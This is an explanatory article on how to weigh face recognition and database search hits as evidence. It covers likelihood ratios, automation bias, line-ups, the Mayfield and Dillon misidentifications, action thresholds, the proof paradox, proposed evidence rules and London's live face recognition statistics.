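Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own judgement. In the extreme case, a reviewer agrees with every match the software reports, whether it is right or wrong. The reviewer's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence that a match is correct.

The order of a list alone can sway an expert. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) ran fingerprint searches and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

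Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar experiment with faces. They showed 149 people recruited online a surveillance image from a real case and three candidates, all presumably innocent, with made-up confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the candidate with the 98 as more similar to the culprit (4.2) than the ones with the 90 (3.6) and the 84 (3.2). But the scores did not affect whom they picked, as candidates with each score received about a third of the choices. It may be more worrying that 74% of participants picked someone, when they should have rejected all three candidates.

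A second task replaced the scores with random facts about the candidates. Of the people who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate with convictions for similar crimes, 23% chose the one who had served in the military, and 26% chose the one who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. The researchers suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but not the dates. Most participants did badly on an attention check, which supports that guess. The first task used white faces and the second used black faces, so the difference between the two tasks' results could also be partly due to race.

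Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested a real program that was right about 93% of the time. In one experiment, 75 people judged pairs of faces after seeing the program's verdict, and for half of the pairs they also saw a similarity percentage. They were about 29 percentage points less accurate when the program was wrong than when it was right. Seeing the similarity percentage made them more certain and raised their overall accuracy by 1.1 points, but it did not help them reject wrong verdicts. In all three experiments, people with the program's help did no better on average than the program alone.

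Removing the percentage but keeping the verdict may be worse. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller et al., 2024) found that people were equally accurate with a similarity score and with a bare verdict, but the bare verdict made them lean towards "match" and feel too confident about difficult pairs. A score at least shows when a case is borderline. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) found that people had more trouble overruling a wrong label than judging the same kind of pair with no label.

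### The Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, which searched its database and got a list of 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner decided the print was Mayfield's, and a second examiner and a supervisor agreed. The Spanish police disagreed and told the FBI so in April, but the FBI arrested Mayfield in May anyway. A court-appointed independent examiner also said the print was Mayfield's. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

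Four experts had therefore made the same wrong identification. They had all examined the same pair of prints, which a search of many millions had selected for its similarity, and the later experts knew what the earlier ones had concluded. Their opinions therefore could not be combined as if they were independent, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 31 billion if each had a ratio of 420. In a 2006 review, the US Justice Department's inspector general blamed the unusual similarity of the prints, and also found that examiners had begun to see details in the blurred print after studying Mayfield's. The Spanish police had not started from the FBI's conclusion, and their opinion turned out to be better evidence than the three that agreed with the FBI's.

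### Why a line-up repeats the search

Police often show a witness a line-up of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. If the police found the suspect through ordinary detective work, an innocent suspect has no particular reason to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness's choice is useful new evidence.

Face-search software picks the person in the pool who looks most like the culprit, and police then usually choose lineup fillers who look like that person. Even an innocent candidate will therefore probably resemble the culprit more than any of the fillers do. A witness who remembers the culprit's face well will tend to choose the candidate for the same reason the software did.

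Argueta and colleagues found that larger pools produce closer lookalikes, and they also put those lookalikes into line-ups. Their 104 participants, all students, learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of others. After a short break, they saw six photographs one at a time. When the man was in the line-up, about 54% picked him. When the researchers replaced him with the best wrong candidate from a pool of 500, 8% picked the lookalike, compared with 20% when the pool held 24,000.

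The likelihood ratio of the witness's choice is therefore about 6.6 for a candidate from the small pool and 2.7 for one from the large pool. A choice with a ratio of 2.7 would raise the 12% candidate to 27%. Real police searches can use pools a thousand times larger, so the ratio for them may be even smaller. Most real witnesses also see the culprit only briefly, whereas these students had several photographs and up to five minutes. The comparison between pools is imperfect because the researchers tested the largest pool in a separate phase with two different target faces.

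A witness's confidence is too weak a guide to show whether a single choice is right. On a scale from 1 to 10, students who picked somebody from a line-up that included the right man rated their confidence at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.2 for those who picked somebody from a line-up with one of the closest lookalikes. The difference is real but small, and both averages include students who picked a filler. Many of the students also relied on hairstyle, and some rejected genuine photographs of a man because his hair had changed.

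If the witness looks at the candidate and says no, that counts slightly against the hit. In the experiment, 46% of participants failed to pick the right man and 80% did not pick the closest lookalike. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which would lower the probability from 12% to 7%.

Indiana has changed its law because of this problem. Since 2026, its police may not hold a line-up for a suspect found by face recognition unless they also have other evidence against that person. The other evidence raises the prior, so even the little that a witness adds can matter, but the law does not make the witness's choice any more independent of the search.

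Witnesses can still provide independent evidence if they remember something the camera did not record, such as an accent, a limp or a tattoo. This evidence is most useful if police write down the description before anybody shows the witness a photograph.

### Counting the same fact twice

A detail in a candidate's file adds little or no new evidence if the search already used it. For example, the candidate may be a man in his forties with a receding hairline, as the culprit appeared to be. If the operator limited the search to men in their forties, every candidate is one, so the match in sex and age has a likelihood ratio of 1 after the search. The hairline probably contributed to the similarity score, so counting it again would exaggerate the evidence.

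A criminal record can also be counted twice. This happens if an analyst gives everyone in an offender database a higher prior, and a juror then treats the existence of the defendant's record as a further reason for suspicion. Details that the prior did not include, such as a distinctive method the person has used before, can still count as evidence.

A second search can also add little to the first. If police run the same still through a driving licence database and get the same man, they have learned mainly that his licence photo looks like his photo in the first database. Different software is somewhat more useful, because it may rely on different features. But a close lookalike is likely to score well in any good program, so the two results are far from independent.

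Double counting is hardest to notice when one piece of evidence has influenced another. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment by Dror and Charlton (2006), in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. If an examiner calls a print a match partly because of a confession, a jury that hears both the confession and the match will count the confession twice, possibly without the jury or the examiner realizing it. Donnelly and Friedman raise a similar concern that a DNA search may taint evidence investigators gather later, because everyone already knows whom the search pointed to.

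### Alibis and missing traces

Later evidence can also lower the odds, by the same calculation. If the candidate is the source, some traces should exist, such as a phone record, a bus ticket or a car on a traffic camera. When investigators look for such a trace and don't find it, the likelihood ratio is the chance of finding nothing if the candidate is the source, divided by the chance of finding nothing if the candidate is not.

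How much a missing trace matters depends on how likely the trace was. If a camera records 95% of the cars that use a road, a car's absence from the footage has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 for the claim that it used the road. If the camera records 10%, the ratio is 0.9, and the absence is almost no evidence either way. If nobody checked the footage, the ratio is 1. A lack of evidence of innocence in a file is therefore evidence of guilt only if somebody searched for such evidence.

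Alibis work the same way. An alibi from a spouse is weak evidence because guilty people can often get one too, while a time-stamped photograph from another city could be almost conclusive. Suppose a DNA search and the prior give odds of 100 to 1 that a man is the source, or 99%. The victim then fails to recognize him, which would happen 10% of the time with the real attacker and 90% with an innocent man. His partner also gives him an alibi, which is half as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Multiplying the odds by 1/9 and 1/2 reduces them to 5.6 to 1, or 85%.

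Donnelly and Friedman point out that when a search produces the suspect, most of the other evidence may favour the suspect. They cite *Regina v. Adams*, an English rape case in which the victim did not pick out the defendant and his girlfriend gave him an alibi.

### The Dillon case

Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida shows what can happen when police count the same resemblance several times and leave out evidence against the match. Most of the details are one side's allegations, from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that Dillon's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union filed against the police.

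On November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The manager told police that he was a regular customer and that she had seen him several times before. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen with a phone. According to the complaint, the man's face in those photographs was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

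The lead investigator looked through booking photographs and the county's sex offender registry without finding a suspect, then sent the pictures to other agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. The investigator recorded the result as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The sergeant allegedly didn't tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. The sheriff's office had access to a Florida database called FACES, which held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If a poor still had a false match probability of 1 in 100,000, a search of that many images would return about 385 false hits.

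The investigator called Dillon the same day. Dillon says he told the investigator that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator allegedly replied, "I'm convinced it's you."

In January 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one by one and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. More than two months had passed since the incident, and she had been too busy that night to see or hear everything the man said to the girl. The police never showed the girl the photographs. That week, an analyst searched licence-plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles and found that no camera in the county had recorded either of them on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

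The investigator applied for a warrant at the end of July. The application allegedly included the 93% figure and the manager's choice but left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26. He spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) also reports that he was later cleared.

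The two pieces of evidence in the warrant application only seemed to confirm each other. Nobody could say how much weight the 93% figure deserved, and a witness who is shown a line-up built around a lookalike may pick the lookalike because of the resemblance. A witness made this kind of mistake in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests that the ACLU attributes to face searches.

The evidence that the application left out did not depend on Dillon's face. Suppose, generously, that the search and the line-up together gave him a 50% chance of being the man in the restaurant. If the cameras had a 70% chance of recording one of his cars had he made the trip, the fact that they recorded none has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which lowers the probability to 23%. This doesn't clear him, because he could have travelled some other way. The manager's remark that the man was a regular is much stronger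 evidence, because Dillon lived 300 miles away. If she were 100 times less likely to say this if the man was Dillon than if he was someone else, the probability would fall further, to 0.3%.

Both ratios are guesses, but even much weaker ones would have left little of the case against Dillon. The manager's statements were also hard to reconcile. She said that the man was a regular and that he was the man in the photograph, which would mean that Dillon regularly made a 600-mile round trip to eat at that McDonald's.

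The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that warrant requests go to the state attorney's office, which decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search, said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The lawsuit began in June 2026. It seeks damages and changes in police policy, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026).

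### Making a check worth more

Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the software's scores, shuffling the candidates, and removing biographical facts such as past convictions before a person reviews the candidates. If the reviewer needs the scores later, they suggest revealing them only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and documenting any change of mind. This protects against automation bias, but reviewers can still confuse similar faces. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers saw no scores and still accepted 21% of the most similar wrong pairs.

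The reviewer should not see the scores, but whoever combines the evidence must, because the score's likelihood ratio is part of the calculation. The results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that a system that hides the score should also hide its verdict.

A second reviewer can help if they don't know the first reviewer's decision. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of right candidates and 30% of close non-matches. If their mistakes are independent, two acceptances have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the 12% candidate to 55%. If they always make the same mistakes, because some lookalikes fool everybody, the second acceptance adds nothing and the probability stays at the 29% reached after the first. The true figure probably lies in between, because even reviewers who work separately are judging the same resemblance. Requiring two acceptances would also lose more right candidates, since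 only 81% would pass if mistakes are independent, compared with 90% for a single reviewer.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check of this kind for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. An organization may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not cover some of the most serious cases. The rule was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027. The Act does not require anyone to measure how often the two people accept close non-matches, so a confirmation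 could meet the legal standard and still have a likelihood ratio of 3 or less.

An agency could measure how often its reviewers accept the wrong person by planting known wrong candidates in the list. Stewart and Kukucka note that in an ordinary line-up, a witness who picks a filler has visibly made a mistake. But every face on a search list is a possible suspect, so a reviewer's mistakes go unnoticed. They propose adding similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they had already died. If reviewers accept 60 of 200 such faces, their false acceptance rate is about 30%. White and colleagues suggest planting known matches as well, to measure how often reviewers accept the right person. With both rates, an agency could calculate the likelihood ratio of its own reviews.

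The planted faces have to resemble the culprit as closely as the real candidates do, or the test will make reviewers look better than they are. Likewise, line-up fillers who resemble the person in the still, and not just the suspect, would make witnesses less likely to pick an innocent suspect. Argueta and colleagues cite work by Bergold and Heaton on the opposite risk, that fillers chosen from a large database may be so similar to the suspect that witnesses pick them too often.

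The most powerful remedy is to leave a fact unrelated to the face out of the search and use it to test the hit. Suppose investigators believe there is a 70% chance that the culprit lives in the town where the crime took place, and only 1% of the people in the pool live there. They search without using the town, then look up the top candidate's address. If the candidate lives there, the likelihood ratio is 70 and the probability rises from 12% to 91%, a larger increase than two independent reviewers would produce. If the candidate lives elsewhere, the probability falls to 4%.

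The investigators could instead have used the town to narrow the search. A local candidate would have ended up with about the same probability, because each local person's prior would have been 70 times higher. But every candidate would then have lived in the town, so the investigators could not have used the address to catch a mistake. Someone reading the file later might also have counted the address a second time. A search needs some facts to keep its list manageable, but the best facts to hold back for later checks are easy to verify, rare among innocent people and unrelated to whatever the software compared.

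## How probable a match must be before someone acts on it

Looking up the top candidate's address could raise the probability that they are the source from 12% to 91%. Whether 91% is high enough depends on what someone plans to do with the match. It is more than enough to justify asking the candidate where they were that night, but it may be too low for an arrest.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Anyone who decides whether to act on a hit can make two mistakes. They can act against the wrong person, or they can hold back when the hit is right. Acting does less harm on average when

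probability that the hit is right × cost of wrongly holding back > probability that it is wrong × cost of a wrong action

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which someone should act:

threshold = cost of a wrong action / (cost of a wrong action + cost of wrongly holding back)

The probability needed to act on a match depends only on how bad it is to act on a wrong match relative to ignoring a right one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful arrest is 20 times as bad as failing to arrest the right person, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

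The posterior odds have to exceed 20 to 1, because acting on a wrong match is 20 times as bad as missing a right one. From a prior of one in a million, that takes a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, a hundred times the top candidate's 200,000. To demonstrate such a ratio by testing alone, a developer would need to score about 60 million random wrong pairs and find none that high. But other evidence can make up the difference. Multiplying the score's ratio of 200,000 by 70 for a local address and 3 for a reviewer's "yes" gives 42 million. Leaving aside the other candidates' scores, that makes the probability of a correct match about 98%.

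Nobody can measure exactly how bad each mistake is, but we can work out what a decision to act implies about them. Someone who arrests a candidate with a 12% chance of being the source is acting as if missing the source were at least seven times as bad as arresting an innocent person. That might be true if a kidnapped child were still missing, but it is hard to defend in a shoplifting case.

Legal scholars use the same reasoning for verdicts. William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted suggests that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold of 91%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this threshold doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If 1,000 defendants were each 92% likely to be guilty, courts would convict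 them all, including about 80 innocent people, and no guilty person would go free. If 600 were 99% likely to be guilty and the other 400 were 50% likely, courts would convict about 6 innocent people and free about 200 guilty ones.

### From reading a file to a conviction

The next table applies the rule to five actions. The cost ratios are only illustrations, and readers can substitute their own.

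| Action | Cost of a wrong action, compared with wrongly holding back | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the person's file | 1 to 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Ask the person a question | 1 to 20 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Freeze a payment | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 million |
| Arrest | 20 to 1 | 95% | 20 million |
| Convict | 100 to 1 | 99% | 100 million |

A hit with a 10% chance of being right justifies the first two actions and none of the others. A detective who reads the file has a 90% chance of wasting one unit of effort, an expected loss of 0.9. Ignoring the file has a 10% chance of losing 100 units, an expected loss of 10. For a conviction, acting wrongly loses 100 units and failing to act loses one, so convicting has an expected loss of 90 and acquitting has one of 0.1.

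The threshold for stopping a payment can vary widely. If a $10,000 payment is about to leave the country for good, and wrongly freezing it would cause the customer $200 of trouble, the bank should freeze it if the probability that the match is correct is above 2%. If an agency wrongly stops a $500 benefit and the family misses its rent, the harm might be $2,000, which puts the threshold at 80%.

The harm from waiting also depends on what else the investigator can do. If police can keep investigating and arrest the candidate next week, waiting only delays the arrest by a week, so the threshold for arresting today is higher than it would be for someone about to board a plane. Easy, low-risk checks are useful because they change the probability before anyone takes a more serious step. For example, a local address would justify much more work on the top candidate, while a distant one would put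 the probability just under the threshold for asking them a question.

American law does not set its thresholds this way. Police may arrest on probable cause, which is well below 95%, though courts have not defined it as a percentage. A conviction also requires more than showing who left a trace. If a man is 99% likely to be the source of the trace, and the source is 90% likely to have committed the crime, he is about 89% likely to be guilty.

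### Limited time and missed cases

By this rule, a bank should read nearly every flag it gets. At the bank with 1,000 fraudsters among a million accounts, the screening software produces 10,940 flags, of which about 9% are right, well above the 1% threshold for reading a file. But if the staff can read only 2,000 of them, chosen at random, they will find about 174 frauds and leave 776 correct flags unread. Raising the software's threshold until the list fits the staff doesn't avoid such losses, because the frauds that drop off the list are missed without anyone knowing.

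When time is short, reading one file means leaving another unread, so investigators should rank hits by expected benefit per hour. This order can differ from a ranking by probability. Suppose the top candidate has a 12% chance of being the source and takes four hours to check, while the runner-up has a 3% chance and takes half an hour. The first check works out to 3 percentage points per hour and the second to 6, so investigators should start with the runner-up. They should also consider the size of the loss, and check a flag with a 5% chance of revealing a $100,000 fraud before one with a 50% chance of revealing a $500 fraud.

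### Whether statistics alone can justify a verdict

The threshold rule implies that a court should convict whenever the probability of guilt is high enough, whatever the kind of evidence. Many philosophers and lawyers reject this because of a group of puzzles called the proof paradox.

In the gatecrasher puzzle, which L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, and a civil court normally needs only a probability above 50%. The organizers could therefore sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. Most people think the organizers should lose. In a criminal version, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict one on that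 basis.

DNA searches produce real cases that look similar. When a database search identifies a defendant whom nobody suspected, called a cold hit, the match and its statistic may be the only evidence. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross, 2021) describes an Irish case, *Wilson v DPP*, in which an expert put the chance of a random match at one in a billion and there was no other evidence. If five million people could have left the DNA, the expected number of other matches is 0.005, so the defendant was about 99.5% likely to be the source, slightly higher than the figure for the prisoners. The Irish judges held that such evidence can be enough for a conviction, and Ross lists English and American decisions that agree.

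Many hits are too weak to raise the paradox. The 40% probability that John Puckett was the source, given 2 million possible sources, is far below any criminal threshold. Ross mentions an English case, *R v Lashley*, that failed because five or six people in the country might have had the same profile. Without other evidence, the defendant would be at most 20% likely to be the source. In *R v Watters*, which critics of statistical evidence often cite, the DNA evidence had not ruled out the defendant's brother. The judges said that the lack of other evidence was not their only reason for allowing the appeal.

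Ross discusses three arguments that statistics alone can never justify a verdict, however high the probability:

- Michael Blome-Tillmann starts from the idea that people should act only on what they know. Someone with a ticket in a huge lottery doesn't know that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will. Courts can't always have knowledge either, but Blome-Tillmann thinks they should require a high enough probability that they have it. Statistics alone can't provide that, because they never give knowledge.
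- Martin Smith asks whether it would take some special explanation for the verdict to be wrong. If an eyewitness is wrong, something must have happened, such as a lie or a trick of the light. If a spectator picked at random turns out to have paid, there is nothing to explain.
- Clayton Littlejohn argues that punishment expresses blame, and that blaming people requires believing they did it, not just being very confident.

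Ross replies that these arguments apply the standards for one person's beliefs to an institution with a different task. A person can stay 99% confident without settling the question, but a court has to find for one side, and refusing to convict does harm when the defendant is almost certainly guilty. Ross suspects that statistical evidence makes people uneasy because its chance of error is explicit, while an eyewitness may be less reliable without anyone putting a number on it.

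Critics can answer that courts do have a way to hedge, because an acquittal means only that the prosecution did not prove its case. A court can therefore acquit without believing the defendant is innocent. That is true, but in practice the court would still be releasing someone who is 99.5% likely to have committed a murder.

Ross would decide separately whether statistics can justify a conviction in each kind of case. Ross thinks courts might reasonably convict on DNA while refusing to convict the prisoners. Ross also would not let a court convict a woman of stealing a games console just because the only other possible thief was a man, even if women committed 99.9% of such thefts. Repeated use of such figures would oppress a whole group.

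The likelihood ratio helps explain why those cases differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument that the gatecrasher statistics have a ratio of 1, because the organizers could present them against any spectator, whether or not that person had paid. Christian Dahlman disputes the figure but argues that such verdicts give people no added reason to obey the law, since those who pay are as likely to lose in court as those who don't. Neither objection works well against a DNA match, because nearly all innocent people would not match, so the evidence depends on whether the defendant left the stain.

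Smith nevertheless treats cold hits like the other puzzles. That seems right for a case like Puckett's, where we would expect one or two other men to match by coincidence, but less convincing when p is one in a quintillion. If a man with such a match turned out not to be the source, people would look for a twin or a laboratory mix-up, which is the sort of special explanation Smith asks for.

In another reply, David Kaye and Dale Nance accept the threshold but question the probability. They argue that a case built only on statistics has suspiciously little evidence, and that missing evidence should count against the side that ought to have it. For hits, this is the same calculation as for missing traces. A DNA match with no other evidence is less troubling in a fifty-year-old case than in one from last month, where police should have been able to find phone records or camera footage.

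### Decisions short of a verdict

The philosophical dispute is mostly about verdicts, and its main arguments lose much of their force when applied to less serious steps. Reading a file blames nobody, so Littlejohn's objection doesn't apply. A detective can also read the file on a 12% hit without violating Blome-Tillmann's principle. Nobody knows that the candidate is the source, but the detective knows that the candidate might be, and is acting on that fact. Investigators can also match a small, reversible step to a small probability, which Ross says courts can't do.

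The law already accepts lower standards for lesser decisions. Ross notes that "reasonable suspicion" often governs police searches and that British officials assess asylum claims by a "reasonable degree of likelihood", both of which require less than a 50% probability.

Ross's worry about demographic statistics still applies as much to deciding whom to question as to deciding whom to convict. If police search a database of people they have arrested before, the same people will keep turning up as false hits, and the tenth visit from a detective does more harm than the first. The harm listed in the table should include that history. Calling an action an "arrest" or a "freeze" can also obscure how close it comes to a punishment. Someone who spends a month in jail before the charges are dropped has suffered much of what a short sentence would have inflicted, so it makes more sense to demand evidence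 specific to that person before an arrest than before a phone call.

### What a report of a hit should state

To use the threshold rule, the person who receives a hit needs every quantity that goes into the posterior. The table lists them and shows how much each could change the top candidate's posterior of 12%.

| The report should state | Why the reader needs it | What could happen to the 12% |
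|---|---|---|
| Size of the pool and who is in it | It sets each person's prior | 93% if the pool held 10,000 people and the others scored low |
| Chance that the source is in the pool | A poor pool can return only wrong candidates | 31% if the source is certainly there, 2% if the chance is one in ten |
| Likelihood ratio, and the tests behind it | It gives the strength of the match | 0.2% if the tests support a ratio of only 3,300 |
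| Number of hits and how strong each was | At most one can be the source | 5.5% if ten other candidates had the same ratio |
| Facts used in the search | The reader must not count them again | A local address properly raises it to 91%, but counting it twice gives 99.9% |
| Contrary evidence, and where investigators looked for it | It can lower the odds | 4% if cameras with a 70% chance of recording the candidate's car did not |

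The advice from Vanderplas and colleagues on reporting database searches covers the first and fourth rows. The other rows require judgement, especially the one for the chance that the source is in the pool. Even a rough range for that chance is much better than no figure, because a reader who sees none will probably assume that the source is in the pool.

A usable report on the top candidate could be short. The analyst would explain that the software compared one blurry still with a million police portraits, estimate the chance that the source is among them at 30% to 70%, and give the likelihood ratios for the first and second candidates, 200,000 and 50,000. The analyst would add that the search used only the image and that nobody had yet checked the candidate's address or phone. A detective could then see that the match justifies a question but not an arrest. The "93% match" in Robert Dillon's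 case included none of this information.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American judges have been working on a rule about what courts should require of AI evidence. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to base their opinions on sufficient data and reliable methods, but it doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of face recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

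Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding AI output to the same standards as expert testimony. According to Law360, the first version covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "basic scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet. Many others, including the ACLU, said that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

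The revised draft in Furman's report covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, with exceptions for cases where other proof, such as convincing validation tests, is enough. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice. An accompanying note lists questions for judges to consider:

- Does the training data represent the population in the case?
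- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the result?
- Have independent evaluators tested it, and do they and the other side have access to it?
- Has the other side received enough information about how and why it works?

These questions would help a court judge the likelihood ratio. For instance, a system validated only on clear portraits would do badly on the second question if the trace was a blurry still. The question about records might also reveal the number of hits and the facts used in the search. But the list omits the size of the pool, the chance that the source is in it, and contrary evidence.

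Under the draft, a judge decides whether a method is reliable, not whether a particular hit is probably right. A judge could reasonably call the software in the running example reliable, even though 91% of its hits in a pool of a million are wrong. But the draft also requires a "reliable application" of the method to the facts of the case, and a judge could use those words to ask about the pool. Judges would be more likely to do so if the note mentioned pool size and the number of candidates.

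The rule is not in force, and it may never be. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send the revised draft out for comment and to consult technical experts in the fall instead. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met again in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. The headline of Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* suggests that the judiciary's wider work on AI rules has also stalled.

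In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. He would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, to statements by AI. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But Bellin calls the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to separating AI evidence that courts should admit from evidence they should exclude.

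Both proposals concern what a court may hear at trial. Police and banks act on most hits long before trial, and many of those cases never reach one.

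## Face searches by police

Police search for faces in two main ways. In one, they compare a picture of an unknown person with a stored pool of photographs to find out who the person is. In the other, called live face recognition, cameras in a street or station compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist of people the police already want to find. (The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page also lists a third use, in which an officer takes someone's picture and runs a search on the spot.)

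London's police publish detailed figures on their live searches, which show very few false matches. The known wrongful arrests in the United States mostly followed searches of stored photographs, and police publish hardly any figures on how often those searches are right.

### How the two searches differ

The table compares a search of FACES, the Florida database in the Dillon case, with a typical live deployment by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met).

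| | Stored photographs (FACES) | Live watchlist (the Met) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | One picture of an unknown person | The face of every passer-by |
| Pool | 38.5 million images | About 18,000 people |
| Comparisons | 38.5 million per search | About 280 million per deployment |
| Prior | The chance that the culprit is in the pool, divided among everyone in it | The share of passers-by who are on the watchlist |
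| Checking a hit | Takes an investigation | Usually takes a short conversation |

Although the watchlist is small, an average deployment makes about seven times as many comparisons as one search of FACES, because the cameras scan nearly 16,000 faces. But the priors are very different. If FACES had a 50% chance of containing the culprit, and each image showed a different person, each person would have a prior of 1 in 77 million. In London, about 1 passer-by in 1,600 sets off a correct alert.

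Checking a match is also much easier in the street. If a camera matches a passer-by with a wanted man, an officer can ask for the passer-by's name and look at a document. When a search of stored photographs matches a man with a blurry still, the police already know his name, but they can't use his driving licence to establish whether he is the person in the still.

### The Met's live results

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live facial recognition deployment from January 6 to October 16, 2026. Its rows add up to 295 deployments and an estimated 4,646,590 faces. The cameras produced 2,878 alerts, or hits, of which 17 were false, and officers made 1,496 arrests. These totals are approximate because a few rows contain clerical errors, such as one with seven alerts that nobody classified as true or false.

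The false alert rate per face was about 1 in 273,000, or 0.0004%. Precision was about 99.4%, but it would be 97.7% if the 49 true alerts that the Met describes as unconfirmed were all wrong. With about 18,000 people on each watchlist, the chance p of a false match in one comparison works out at roughly 1 in 5 billion.

These results are close to those for the year to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts, so precision was 99.5%.

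A low false alert rate per face is easy to achieve because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. Cameras that never produced an alert would have a rate of zero. Precision is a better guide to whether to trust an alert, but it depends on how many wanted people walk past. The next table holds the Met's 2026 false alert rate constant and varies the number of correct alerts.

| Correct alerts per million faces | False alerts per million faces | Precision |
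|---|---|---|
| 616 (the Met in 2026) | 3.7 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 73% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 21% |
| 0 | 3.7 | 0% |

Two trials came close to the top and bottom rows. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) fixed cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and gave one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Met reported one arrest every 35 minutes in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The British Transport Police, who police the railways, ran a separate trial at London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

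The two false alert rates are similar, and one false alert in each trial is too few to tell which rate was really lower. But the precision in the railway trial was zero. At the Met's rate of correct alerts, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 correct alerts, so chance can't explain the difference. Perhaps hardly anyone on the railway watchlist used those stations, or perhaps they did and the cameras missed them. The alerts can't show which, because nobody counts the wanted people who walk past without setting one off. The Met's recall is unknown for the same reason.

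### The dispute over live use

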